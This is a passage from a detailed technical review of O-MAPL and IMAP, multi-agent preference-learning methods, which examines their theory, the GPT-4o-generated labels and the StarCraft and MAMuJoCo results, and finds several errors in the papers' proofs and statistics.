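The method described so far would also work for a single agent. Teams add a difficulty because Q depends on the joint action. O-MAPL therefore builds Q from per-agent values qᵢ, using the weighted sum described earlier, with weights wᵢ and an added term b. It combines per-agent state values vᵢ(oᵢ) into the team's V in the same way. In the running example, two agents could have weights of 0.5 and 1. If both have a local value of 1, the team's Q is 1.5. If the second agent switches to an action with a local value of 0.3, the team's Q falls to 0.8. If the agents' local state values at the next step are 0.8 and 0.6, the team's V there is 1.

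A label then trains each agent's values in proportion to that agent's weight. When the label favours the first segment, the slope of the loss with respect to that segment's implied reward is −(1 − 0.67), or −0.33. Before the bonus term is included, the first agent's value therefore gets a correction of 0.17 and the second agent's a correction of 0.33. As in MAPT, unequal weights allow unequal credit, but the weights come from the same team labels. A large weight does not by itself mean that an agent contributed a lot, because doubling the weight and halving the agent's values would give the same team value.

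Many online methods, including QMIX, use a more flexible two-layer mixing function. Bui and colleagues reject it because it tends to overfit small offline datasets and would undermine their mathematical results.

Their practical algorithm, however, is less restrictive than a sum with fixed weights. Hyper-networks, which are networks that output the weights of another network, compute the wᵢ and b from all the agents' observations. For the Q-function, they also receive the joint action. The term b alone could then assign any value to any joint action, so Q can represent the game in which two agents must match, which a sum with fixed weights cannot. But when the weights change with the joint action, each agent's action with the highest qᵢ may not be part of the best joint action. Results that treat the weights as fixed also do not apply to the algorithm that Bui and colleagues ran.

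### Learning V without listing every joint action

The formula for V sums over all joint actions, which is impractical for a large team. With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. O-MAPL avoids this calculation with a loss function from Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*. For recorded pairs of states and joint actions, the extreme-V loss is the average of

exp((Q − V)/β) − (Q − V)/β − 1.

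To find the best V for a state, set the derivative with respect to V to zero. This requires the average of exp((Q − V)/β) over the recorded actions to be 1, and solving for V gives

V = β log(average of exp(Q/β)).

Recorded actions occur with probability μ, so this average is the weighted sum in the definition of V. In the example with β = 0.5 and V = 1.26, the two exponentials are 1.60 and 0.40, which average to 1. Garg and colleagues derive the loss by assuming that errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random quantities. They also prove that the loss has a single minimum.

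The loss penalizes a V that is too low more than one that is too high. With β = 0.5, the loss is 4.4 when V is 1 too low and 1.1 when V is 1 too high. This asymmetry moves V above the average and towards the best recorded actions. The exponential also makes the loss very sensitive to large errors. If V is 5 too low, the loss is about 22,000. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) tries to make this kind of training more stable.

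The loss also works only if the network generalises across similar situations. In a large environment, hardly any joint observation occurs twice. If the network fitted each one separately, the best V for each would equal the Q of the only action recorded there. Q − V would then be zero everywhere, and all recorded actions would look equally good. V is useful only if it averages over recordings of teams acting differently in similar situations.

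### The training loop

O-MAPL repeats three updates, each on a batch of labelled trajectory pairs:

1. It adjusts the local Q-networks and the mixing network to increase the likelihood of the labels plus the bonus φ.
2. It adjusts the local V-networks to reduce the extreme-V loss.
3. It adjusts each agent's policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V.

The policies never influence the values, so the third update could wait until the first two have finished. O-MAPL is a one-phase method in the sense that it doesn't need a complete reward model before it starts learning values.

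Alternating between the first two updates should work, at least in an idealised case. Hejna and Sadigh assume that the regularised loss has exactly one best reward function, r*. Fitting Q perfectly while V stays fixed then gives Q = r* + γE[V(s′)]. When the algorithm updates V and fits Q again, the implied reward is still r*, but Q takes one more step of the future into account. For example, if a single state always leads back to itself, with one action, a reward of 0.6 and γ = 0.9, successive rounds starting from V = 0 give values of 0.6, 1.14 and 1.63, which approach the correct value of 6.

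This argument assumes that Q can be any function. Using a weighted sum with fixed weights restricts Q, so the rewards that Q can imply depend on the current V. The best-fitting reward may change from one round to the next, and the argument no longer guarantees convergence. The hyper-networks remove this restriction, but O-MAPL takes small steps on neural networks instead of fitting Q perfectly before each update of V. Bui and colleagues do not prove that the full loop converges.

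### What the concavity result guarantees

Bui and colleagues do prove results about the shape of the individual objectives. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Concave functions are easier to maximise because they have no lower peaks where an algorithm could get stuck. Bui and colleagues state that the preference objective is concave in the local values q and in the mixing weights w, and that the extreme-V loss is convex in the local values v, which is the corresponding property for minimisation. They conclude that this guarantees unique convergence in theory and stable training in practice.

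The proof of concavity in q is sound. With the weights and v fixed, the implied reward is a linear function of q. The log-likelihood of the labels and φ are both concave in the implied rewards, and a concave function of a linear function is concave, so both are also concave in q. The same reasoning works for w when q and v are fixed.

But the algorithm changes q and w together, and the implied reward contains their product. Consider one agent, one-step segments and next states with value 0. Let the preferred segment have q = 0, so that its implied reward is 0 whatever the weight, and let the rejected segment have an implied reward of wq. Compare three settings:

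| w | q | Implied reward wq | Log-likelihood plus φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.69 |

The middle row lies halfway between the other two, but its objective is lower than both, so the objective is not jointly concave in q and w. Bui and colleagues do not claim joint concavity, since their proof treats q and w one at a time, but their conclusion about convergence would need a stronger result than the one they prove.

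Even with fixed weights, the best local values are not unique. For example, with weights of 0.5 and 1, adding 1 to all of the first agent's values and subtracting 0.5 from all of the second's leaves the team value unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because O-MAPL uses only the team's Q and V to train the policies.

A larger limitation is that none of these results covers the neural networks used in the experiments. Training adjusts the parameters of a network that outputs q, and parameters in different layers multiply one another, so an objective that is concave in q is generally not concave in the parameters. The same applies to w, which the hyper-networks compute. Non-concave objectives are normal in deep learning, and networks often train well with them, but the proposition cannot explain why O-MAPL's networks would.

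Bui and colleagues show that two-layer mixing can make the loss non-convex even in the local values alone. A simple example has one agent and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let V = max(v, 0), Q = 1 and β = 1. The extreme-V loss is 0.72 at both v = −1 and v = 0, and 0 at v = 1. Because the loss is flat around v = −1, an algorithm that starts there gets no indication that it should increase v. Linear mixing avoids this problem in the mixing step, but the problem may still occur inside the networks that compute v.

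### From a team value to individual policies

The formula for the best policy, π*, gives probabilities for joint actions, but each agent must act on its own observation. O-MAPL bridges this gap with weighted behaviour cloning. Every agent learns to imitate the recordings by maximising the average of

exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ).

In the example with β = 0.5, the agents imitate the better joint action with a weight of 1.60 and the worse one with 0.40. All agents share the same weight at each moment, so a good joint action gives a unit standing in the corner the same weight as one that is fighting. This can even out across many recordings. If standing in the corner doesn't affect Q and is unrelated to what the teammates do, it appears equally often with high and low weights, and the policy keeps it at its recorded frequency.

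Bui and colleagues prove that training the agents separately in this way gives the same result as training them together. If the agents choose independently given their observations, the probability of a joint action is the product π₁ × … × πₙ, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log π(a | s) = log π₁(a₁ | o₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | oₙ).

The joint cloning objective therefore splits into one term per agent. No agent's policy appears in another agent's term, so maximising each term separately also maximises the sum. This holds for any mixing, because the weights exp((Q − V)/β) are fixed numbers at this point. Bui and colleagues call this property global-local consistency.

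The theorem compares only product policies. The best product policy can differ from the optimal joint policy π*, as the left-or-right matching game shows. Suppose that the recordings contain all four combinations equally often, that β is 0.1, and that the algorithm has learned Q perfectly. The weight is 2.0 for the two matching combinations and almost 0 for the others, so π* plays left-left half the time and right-right half the time. But left and right have equal total weight for each agent, so each learns to choose them with probability 0.5. Acting independently, the two agents match only half the time and earn 0.5 on average, while π* earns nearly 1.

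A better product policy in this game is for both agents to always go left, which earns 1, or 0.86 after the penalty for departing from the recordings. Weighted cloning doesn't find this policy because it fits the product policy that best imitates π*, and π* uses both solutions. The theorem's "optimal" therefore refers to the cloning objective, not the reward. Coordination is easier when the agents' observations contain a shared cue, or when most of the recorded teams settled on the same solution.

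Bui and colleagues avoid this gap in their next theorem by assuming that the mixing weights are fixed and that the recorded agents acted independently of one another. Under these assumptions, π* is itself a product. However, a sum with fixed weights cannot represent the matching game. The independence assumption is also doubtful for their datasets, which combine poor, medium and expert teams. If one agent plays like an expert, the recording probably comes from an expert team, which makes expert play by its teammates more likely.

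The theorem then gives a formula for each agent's policy:

πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) = (η/Δ) μᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) exp((wᵢqᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − uᵢvᵢ(oᵢ))/β),

where uᵢ is the agent's weight in V, η collects the values of its teammates, and Δ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bui and colleagues interpret η/Δ as a sign of credit assignment, since it seems to make each agent's policy depend on its teammates' values. But they define Δ as a sum in which every term contains the same η, so η cancels. The part with vᵢ cancels as well, because it is the same for all of the agent's actions. What remains is

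πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) = μᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) exp(wᵢqᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ)/β) / Σ μᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) exp(wᵢqᵢ(oᵢ, a′)/β),

with the sum running over all of the agent's possible actions a′. This depends on the agent's own values, its weight and its recorded behaviour. Teammates matter only earlier, when the team labels train qᵢ and wᵢ. A further proposition expresses vᵢ as a log-sum-exp of qᵢ plus a correction that contains η/Δ. After the same cancellation it reduces to vᵢ = vᵢ, so it does not constrain the local values at all.

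Weighted cloning still has practical advantages over calculating policies from a formula like this one. It doesn't require an estimate of μᵢ, it works with continuous actions, and it can use the more flexible Q-function that the hyper-networks produce.

### How much of the two-phase problem remains

In principle, leaving out the reward model does not change the learned policy. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under the idealised conditions above, their method finds the optimal policy for r*, the same reward function that a two-phase method would find with the same labels and penalty. If the labels are misleading or miss an important situation, both methods learn from the same flawed reward. Errors still accumulate over time, because the Q-function has to satisfy the same Bellman equation.

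Any advantage of a one-phase method must therefore come from imperfect training. It has fewer networks to tune and no fixed reward model whose mistakes later training can exploit. But its implied reward keeps changing as the policy learns. Hejna and Sadigh report that this sometimes made training less stable than with a fixed reward, and they call it a core limitation.

Hejna and Sadigh's results do not support Bui and colleagues' general claim that training on Q-values has been shown to outperform training on rewards. Hejna and Sadigh compared their one-phase method with a carefully tuned two-phase baseline on eight robot tasks with labels from real people. The baseline averaged 84 and the one-phase method averaged 79. The one-phase method was ahead on two tasks and behind on six, although four of those six differences were small.

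Hejna and Sadigh emphasize consistency more. Their method's scores had an average standard deviation of 4.8 across repeated training runs, compared with 8.2 for the baseline. But nearly all of this difference comes from one task, a hopping robot, where the baseline's standard deviation was 35. Without that task, the averages are 4.5 for their method and 4.4 for the baseline. One bad failure in eight tasks is a reasonable argument for the simpler method, but it doesn't show that reward models generally make training erratic.

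Bui and colleagues' claim that reward models need especially many labels is the weakest of their three objections. Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of computer-generated labels on five other robot tasks. With 500 labels, the two-phase baseline averaged 44 and the one-phase method 41; with 4,000, they averaged 60 and 63. If the claim were right, the one-phase method should have had its largest advantage with the fewest labels, but it scored slightly lower than the baseline there.

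O-MAPL may get less out of scarce labels than a two-phase method does, because it trains only on labelled trajectories. A two-phase method can also apply its reward model to unlabelled recordings, and Hejna and Sadigh use such recordings to train V as well. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that O-MAPL still needs many labelled trajectories. They trained it on 2,000 pairs for each StarCraft battle and 1,000 for each robot task, and report that it beat a two-phase baseline on nearly all of these tasks.

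## How O-MAPL compares with two-phase learning and simpler baselines

Bui and colleagues compared O-MAPL with four baselines on 19 StarCraft battles and three simulated robots. O-MAPL won more often than the two-phase baseline in all 19 battles. However, that baseline did slightly worse on average than simply imitating the preferred recordings, so beating it is weak evidence against two-phase learning in general.

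### The recordings, the labels and the baselines

Four of the battles come from SMAC and fifteen from SMACv2. The SMACv2 battles cover StarCraft's three factions (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) in five sizes, from 5 units against 5 to 20 against 23. The robots are the hopper, ant and half-cheetah from MAMuJoCo.

Each task needed recordings of both good and bad play. Most came from existing datasets of teams trained with online algorithms and recorded at different skill levels. SMACv2 had only a medium-skill dataset, so Bui and colleagues recorded poor and expert teams themselves. They then sampled the 2,000 pairs per battle and 1,000 per robot from these recordings.

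The experiments used two sets of preference labels. The rule-based labels, called tier labels, always favour the trajectory from the better dataset. For the other set, GPT-4o was prompted with a summary of how two battles ended and selected the better one. The robot tasks have only tier labels, because their recorded states contain nothing like health points that a prompt could usefully describe.

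The four baselines are:

- Behaviour cloning imitates the preferred trajectory in each pair and ignores the rejected one.
- IIPL gives every agent its own copy of Hejna and Sadigh's single-agent method. Each agent has to explain the team's label using only its own observations and actions.
- IPL-VDN works like O-MAPL, except that it adds up the agents' values with all weights fixed at 1.
- SL-MARL fits a reward model to the labels and then trains policies on the learned reward with OMIGA, an existing offline MARL algorithm.

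Bui and colleagues' description of SL-MARL mentions no comparisons between teammates, so it is closer to the simplest two-phase pipeline than to DPM.

### Win rates and returns

The table averages the published win rates, in per cent. The main results in the conference paper are the same as in Bui and colleagues' first preprint.

| Battles and labels | Behaviour cloning | IIPL | IPL-VDN | SL-MARL | O-MAPL |
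|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 4 battles, tier labels | 41.6 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 32.5 | 47.9 |
| SMACv2, teams of 5, tier labels | 29.7 | 27.1 | 40.6 | 38.7 | 43.0 |
| SMACv2, teams of 10, tier labels | 21.8 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 | 31.5 |
| SMACv2, teams of 20, tier labels | 17.5 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 12.4 | 26.2 |
| All 19 battles, tier labels | 25.8 | 22.8 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| All 19 battles, GPT-4o labels | 29.9 | 26.6 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 38.5 |

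O-MAPL beat SL-MARL in every battle with both kinds of label, but the margin varied a lot. With tier labels, O-MAPL won 93.2% of the time in the SMAC battle called corridor, while SL-MARL won 49.0%. Their win rates were 53.7% and 40.6% on Protoss 10 against 10, and only 35.2% and 33.0% on Zerg 5 against 5. In SMACv2, O-MAPL's average lead grew from 4 points for teams of 5 to 14 points for teams of 20.

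IPL-VDN came much closer to O-MAPL. With tier labels, it was ahead on two battles, level on one and behind on 16, with an average difference of 2.6 points. With GPT-4o labels, it was ahead on one, level on one and behind on 17.

The methods differ less in return than in win rate, and return in StarCraft also includes reward for damage done in lost battles. In a battle of two units against 64, all five methods had returns between 19.0 and 19.3 with tier labels, while their win rates ranged from 60% to 74%. SL-MARL's return was slightly higher than O-MAPL's in one battle with tier labels and in two with GPT-4o labels.

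O-MAPL also had the highest return on all three robots. It scored 1,114 on the hopper, where SL-MARL scored 890 and behaviour cloning 808. The differences were smaller on the ant (1,406, 1,334 and 1,304, in the same order) and the half-cheetah (4,382, 4,234 and 4,120). On those two robots, IPL-VDN also scored higher than SL-MARL.

O-MAPL's returns were still low in absolute terms. With tier labels, its return was below the average return of its own dataset on 11 of the 19 battles. The same happened on the hopper, whose recordings average 1,354, and on the ant, whose recordings average 1,515. The dataset average is a fairly low standard because it includes the poor recordings, so a method that learns which recordings are better should be able to exceed it. On most tasks, O-MAPL did best of the five methods, but all five were below this average.

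### What the plus-or-minus values measure

Bui and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds and tested it for 32 episodes at each evaluation. Their win rates have very large plus-or-minus values, which they describe as the standard deviation across the four seeds. For example, O-MAPL's win rate on Protoss 10 against 10 is 53.7 ± 23.6.

The ± values can't all be standard deviations over four win rates. IIPL's reported win rate on a battle of six units against eight is 0.2% ± 2.2. Four win rates that average 0.2% vary most when one is 0.8% and the others are zero, and their standard deviation is then only about 0.4.

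The plus-or-minus values appear to describe how much the win rate varies between batches of four episodes. Allowing for rounding, every win rate with tier labels is a multiple of 1/512, so each one probably comes from 512 episodes. That would be four rounds of evaluation, with four seeds and 32 episodes per seed in each round. IIPL's 0.2% would then be a single win. If we divide the 512 episodes into 128 groups of four, one group has a win rate of 25% and the rest have zero, and the standard deviation across the groups rounds to 2.2. The plus-or-minus values would therefore be large because each batch is so small, and the averages would be less uncertain than those values suggest.

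If episodes are independent, the standard error of a win rate p from n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For O-MAPL on Protoss 10 against 10, this is √(0.537 × 0.463/512), or 2.2 percentage points. It is also 2.2 points for SL-MARL, so the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. The difference is 13.1 points, more than four times its standard error, so luck in the test battles is unlikely to explain it.

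The comparison with IPL-VDN is less clear on individual tasks. In the battle against 64 enemies, O-MAPL won 74.4% and IPL-VDN won 71.1%. Bui and colleagues describe O-MAPL's result as significantly better than all other methods, but its lead over IPL-VDN is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, 2.8 points. On Protoss 5 against 5, IPL-VDN led by a single win, 279 to 278 (54.5% to 54.3%). But O-MAPL was ahead in 16 of the 18 battles where the two didn't tie. If the methods were equally good and the battles independent, one of them would lead in at least 16 only about 0.1% of the time, so O-MAPL's advantage is probably real, though small.

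The calculation leaves out differences between training runs, because testing one trained team over many episodes cannot show whether another run would have produced a worse team. The reported spreads give some evidence about these differences. SL-MARL's result on corridor, for example, is 49.0 ± 22.8. If it had won nearly every battle in two runs and almost none in the other two, the spread across groups of four would be close to 50. If every run had won about half its battles, chance alone would give a spread of 25. The reported 22.8 is close to 25, so SL-MARL probably did about equally badly in all four runs, which points to a systematic problem rather than one unlucky run.

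For the robots, it is harder to check what the plus-or-minus values mean. If they measure the spread across seeds, only O-MAPL's lead over SL-MARL on the hopper is clearly larger than its standard error. The lead is 224 on the hopper (standard error 89), 72 on the ant (standard error 111) and 148 on the half-cheetah (standard error 179).

### Why the two-phase baseline may have lost

With tier labels, behaviour cloning beat SL-MARL on nine battles, tied on one and lost on nine. Its wins included all six SMACv2 battles with teams of 20. With GPT-4o labels, it beat SL-MARL on eight battles. Cloning also uses the preference labels, because they determine which trajectories it imitates. An offline algorithm with a useless reward would tend to imitate the rejected trajectories as well, and would probably do worse than cloning. SL-MARL may therefore have benefited from its reward model, but often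 no more than cloning benefited from discarding the rejected half of the data.

Bui and colleagues suggest that SL-MARL failed on corridor because a separate reward phase is less suited to tasks that need strong coordination. But coordination was probably not the main obstacle, since cloning and IIPL won 89.3% and 89.8% of their battles there, and neither has any mechanism for coordinating the agents during training.

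Accumulated reward errors are a more plausible explanation. Corridor recordings last up to 394 steps, longer than in any other battle, which gives errors more time to build up. But length alone can't explain the failure, because SL-MARL did better than cloning on all three robots, where recordings last up to 1,000 steps.

SL-MARL also differs from O-MAPL in several ways at once. It has a separate reward model, a different offline algorithm and possibly a different way of turning team values into individual policies. Bui and colleagues associate OMIGA with calculating each agent's policy from its local values, which they criticise because the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. O-MAPL uses weighted cloning instead. Any of these differences could produce a 10-point gap.

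Tuning could also explain why SL-MARL lost to O-MAPL, since Hejna and Sadigh's two-phase baseline did well when carefully tuned. Bui and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters for all their experiments. They don't give the reward model's size, training time or stopping rule, so SL-MARL could have lost mainly because nobody tuned it for teams of 20. The paper also doesn't specify whether OMIGA trained only on the labelled trajectories. If it did, SL-MARL gained nothing from unlabelled ones.

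The other baselines help separate some of these effects. IIPL, IPL-VDN and O-MAPL all learn in one phase, but their average win rates with tier labels are 22.8%, 32.5% and 35.1%. IIPL does worse than SL-MARL, so learning in one phase is not enough by itself. The largest improvement, nearly 10 points between IIPL and IPL-VDN, comes from fitting one team value to the team label instead of fitting each agent's value to it separately. If an agent stands in a corner while its team wins, IIPL has to attribute the win to that agent's behavior, while IPL-VDN can account for it through the teammates' values.

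Learning the weights adds another 2.6 points, though some of this may come from the mixing network's access to the joint action.

The design of the mixing network can matter much more than the difference between one phase and two. In a test added for the conference version, Bui and colleagues replaced O-MAPL's one-layer network with a two-layer network. The average win rate with tier labels fell from 35.1% to 15.0%, well below behaviour cloning. On corridor it fell from 93.2% to zero. These results fit both of their objections to two-layer mixing, that it overfits and that it is harder to optimise. They do not report how well the two-layer version fitted its training labels, which would help distinguish the two explanations. One poor design choice can therefore lower a one-phase method's average win rate by about 20 percentage points, twice O-MAPL's average lead over SL-MARL. A similarly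 poor choice in SL-MARL's reward model would be enough to explain that lead.

Three additional experiments would help find the cause:

1. Train OMIGA on the true reward, as Kou and colleagues did with ICQ. If it then did well, the algorithm itself would not be the main cause.
2. Train OMIGA on the rewards that O-MAPL's values imply. If it still did badly, the reward model would not be the main cause.
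3. Fit a reward model, keep it fixed, and then use O-MAPL's own mixing network, value updates and weighted cloning. This would come closest to changing only the number of phases.

Without these controls, the experiments support O-MAPL as a complete system more than they support one-phase learning in general. The ranking also doesn't always hold, since two-phase training did better than direct preference learning for the teams of language models described in a later section.

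### What happens with fewer labels

Another test in the conference version is relevant to whether two-phase methods need especially many labels. Bui and colleagues kept only 25%, 50% or 75% of the preference data. The table shows the average return over the 19 battles with tier labels.

| Method | 25% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| IPL-VDN | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| SL-MARL | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| O-MAPL | 11.3 | 14.1 |

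O-MAPL was best in both cases, and its average lead over SL-MARL grew slightly, from 1.0 to 1.3, when data was scarce. But IPL-VDN, which also learns in one phase, fell behind SL-MARL with a quarter of the data. The same happened on all three robots. On the hopper, for example, IPL-VDN's return fell to 349, while SL-MARL's fell only to 617.

This agrees with Hejna and Sadigh's single-agent results, in which the one-phase method had no advantage when labels were few. Removing the reward model alone does not seem to reduce the number of labels needed. O-MAPL's advantage with little data must come at least partly from something IPL-VDN lacks, and the learned mixing is the obvious candidate.

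Even O-MAPL's hopper return fell from 1,114 to 629 with a quarter of the data, almost the same as SL-MARL's. When a method trains only on labelled trajectories, removing pairs also removes trajectories, so the test doesn't separate the effect of fewer labels from the effect of fewer trajectories. Separating them would require keeping all the trajectories and hiding only some of the labels.

### Tier labels and GPT-4o labels

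O-MAPL won more often with GPT-4o's labels than with tier labels on 18 of the 19 battles, and its average win rate rose from 35.1% to 38.5%. The exception was Zerg 20 against 23, where its win rate fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. Bui and colleagues conclude that language models could provide rich and cheap preference data.

The data was cheap, at about $43 for all 38,000 pairs, or roughly a tenth of a cent per pair. But "rich" overstates how much information GPT-4o received. In the sample prompt, each battle is described only by the final health of every unit, the number of deaths on each side, the total remaining health and the number of steps. GPT-4o is told to assess how the agents' actions contributed to victory, but the prompt doesn't show whether a unit drew fire, attacked the right target or stayed out of the fight, because it contains no actions.

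The prompt also specifies that GPT-4o should favour battles in which its side kept more health and the enemy lost more, and the shorter battle if they are otherwise similar. GPT-4o answers with the number of the better trajectory, or with zero for a tie. In the example, one trajectory ends with two badly injured allied units against one enemy, and the other ends with all the allies dead and two enemies alive. Choosing between them requires little knowledge of StarCraft. A short program could apply nearly the same rule to the same numbers, and would be a useful baseline for the language model.

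If two teams suffer equally heavy defeats, the rule also counts the shorter recording as better, so the label favours the team that lost faster. A losing team usually wants to survive longer, so these labels could teach it the wrong behaviour.

Tier labels, like Kou and colleagues' individual labels, depend on which policies played and not on what happened in the battle. Suppose that expert teams win 60% of their battles and medium teams win 40%. In 16% of random expert–medium pairs (0.4 × 0.4), the expert team loses and the medium team wins, but the tier label still ranks the expert team's defeat higher. Such cases are more likely in SMACv2, where an expert team can lose because of unlucky starting conditions.

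This label is often wrong if it is meant to identify the trajectory with the higher total reward, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but it may be right if it is meant to identify better decisions, because a good team can decide well and still lose. GPT-4o's labels have the opposite problem, since they would favor a medium team that won by luck. A later section covers how much label errors affect the learned reward.

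GPT-4o's criteria are also close to how the experiments measure success. A team wins by killing all the enemies, and the prompt favours recordings in which more enemies died. This may explain why every method had a higher average win rate with GPT-4o's labels. Behaviour cloning improved in all 19 battles, from 25.8% to 29.9% on average. Since cloning uses the labels only to choose which trajectories to imitate, the ones GPT-4o preferred must have been better examples of how to win than those preferred under the tier labels.

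This still does not measure how accurate GPT-4o is. That would require counting how often its choice agrees with a trusted answer for the same pair, such as the true return or an expert player's judgement. Bui and colleagues report no such count, although they had the returns. They also don't specify whether both kinds of label cover the same pairs. Tier labels can only rank recordings from different datasets, while GPT-4o can also compare two recordings from the same one. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a different selection of pairs.

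Another test used labels from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, instead of GPT-4o. O-MAPL's average win rate fell to 34.1%, slightly below its result with tier labels, and GPT-4o's labels gave better results on 18 of the 19 battles. This suggests that label quality does matter. The smaller model may make more mistakes when it compares long lists of numbers, but without agreement rates it is impossible to tell how many more, or how many wrong labels it takes to lower the win rate by 4 points.

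The rewards implied by O-MAPL's values are not a good substitute for measuring accuracy either. Bui and colleagues found that the gap in total reward between preferred and rejected trajectories was usually larger with GPT-4o's labels than with tier labels. On Terran 20 against 23, the gaps were about 33 and 17. They suggest that a larger gap could make learning more decisive, but it only means that O-MAPL can predict the labels confidently. Deaths and health are often visible in the agents' observations, so labels based on them should be easy to predict even if they follow a poor rule.

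O-MAPL may predict tier labels without recognising success. Expert and poor teams probably move and fight differently, so a network could predict the label by recognising which team made the recording. The gaps are consistent with this, since even the smallest average gap with tier labels, about 7 on Zerg 5 against 5, corresponds to a preference probability of 0.999. If 10% of the labels were unpredictable errors, the best gap for an otherwise typical pair would be 2.2. O-MAPL either memorised many of the labels or found features that predict them almost perfectly.

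Neither source of labels resembles a person watching the battles. Bui and colleagues state that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for MARL. A person watching 20 units fight another 23 would miss much of what happened, and people might disagree about whether a costly victory is better than a well-played narrow defeat. These experiments do not test whether O-MAPL would keep its lead over IPL-VDN, or even over behaviour cloning, with human labels.

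## Preferences made from win-or-lose outcomes and unlabelled recordings

Labelling the recordings in O-MAPL's experiments required either knowing how skilled each recorded team was or paying for GPT-4o to compare the recordings. Bui and colleagues, who developed O-MAPL, have since proposed two methods that make labels from less information. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) presents IMAP, which compares the results of finished episodes while the agents are still learning. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) starts from an unsorted mixture of good and bad recordings, uses comparisons to pick out the good ones, and trains a team to imitate them. Both methods compute implied rewards from learned values, as O-MAPL does.

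### How IMAP turns results into rewards

IMAP is an online method for tasks with a sparse reward. In its StarCraft experiments, the team receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing otherwise. If five units fight for 50 steps, they make 250 decisions, and the team receives a single reward for all 250.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The current policies play a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm pairs up episodes and labels the one with the higher final return as better.
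3. It fits the agents' Q-values, state values and mixing weights to these labels in the same way as O-MAPL.
4. It computes an implied reward at every time step, both for the team and for each agent.
5. It trains the policies on these rewards, and the new policies play the next batch.

The last step uses MAPPO, the multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation, a standard online algorithm. MAPPO trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's future reward. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, its advantage is positive and MAPPO makes the policy more likely to choose it. MAPPO also limits each update so that the policy doesn't change too quickly.

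IMAP has no separate reward network, but it brings back part of what O-MAPL had removed, because its policies train on a learned reward and can exploit mistakes in that reward.

### Local advantages

In standard MAPPO, all agents share one advantage, regardless of what each contributed. IMAP uses this global advantage only to train the critic, and trains each agent's policy with a local advantage based on that agent's implied reward.

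The local rewards come from the mixing weights. In the earlier O-MAPL example, two agents had weights of 0.5 and 1, local Q-values of 1 each, and local state values of 0.8 and 0.6 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, their local rewards are 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 and 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. Their weighted sum, 0.60, is the team's implied reward.

If V is the critic's prediction, the one-step global advantage is R + γV(s′) − V(s). The local version is

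δᵢ = rᵢ + (γ/wᵢ)(V(s′) − V(s)),

and MAPPO adds up these terms over the following steps with shrinking weights. Bui and colleagues state that the weighted local advantages add up to the global one, apart from a constant. With the formula as printed, they don't. Suppose the critic predicts 1.3 before the action and 1 after it. The global advantage is 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.3 = 0.2. The local ones are −0.26 and 0.19, and their weighted sum is only 0.06. The reason is that each agent's formula contains the whole change in the team's value, so the sum counts it once per agent. In a team of ten, this shared part would be about ten times too large, which works against the purpose of giving each agent its own signal. Dividing γV(s′) − V(s) equally among the agents would fix the sum, and the code may well do something like this.

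A second result states that updating each policy with its local advantage is consistent with improving the joint policy. The proof assumes that one agent's actions don't affect another agent's local advantage. But if one unit draws fire so that another can shoot safely, the first unit's actions affect the shooter's later rewards, and the proof leaves that contribution out of the first unit's update. Local advantages are therefore a plausible heuristic, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

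### Results in StarCraft and simulated robots

Bui and colleagues compared IMAP with three baselines, using five training runs per method and task:

- SparseMAPPO trains directly on the final reward.
- SL-MAPPO fits an ordinary reward network to the preference labels by supervised learning and trains MAPPO on its output.
- Online-IPL is essentially O-MAPL with fresh recordings.

The table shows the published win rates (%), averaged over three SMACv2 battles per faction. IMAP-Rule labels pairs by their results, and IMAP-LLM gets its labels from Qwen-4B, a small language model.

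| Method | Protoss | Terran | Zerg | All nine battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseMAPPO | 0.0 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Online-IPL | 10.6 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| SL-MAPPO | 21.3 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 22.3 |
| IMAP-Rule | 33.6 | 34.9 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| IMAP-LLM | 37.1 | 40.0 | 30.7 | 35.9 |

IMAP-Rule beat all three baselines in every battle. Of the other two learned-reward methods, the two-phase baseline beat Online-IPL in eight of the nine battles, which reverses the result from O-MAPL's own experiments. One likely reason is that Online-IPL's weighted cloning keeps a team close to its recorded behaviour, which helps when the team can't try anything new but slows improvement online.

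An ablation that gives all of IMAP's agents the shared advantage helps separate the effects of the two new components. In this version, IMAP and SL-MAPPO both train MAPPO on a learned team reward and differ mainly in how they represent it. The table shows win rates for the ten-against-ten battles and total rewards for four MAMuJoCo robots. The reacher's scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

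| Method | Protoss | Terran | Zerg | Hopper | Reacher | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseMAPPO | 0.0 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 189 | −489 | 1,824 | 16.3 |
| Online-IPL | 9.4 | 23.4 | 14.4 | 244 | −359 | 1,778 | 23.1 |
| SL-MAPPO | 21.4 | 28.2 | 21.0 | 296 | −358 | 2,479 | 29.8 |
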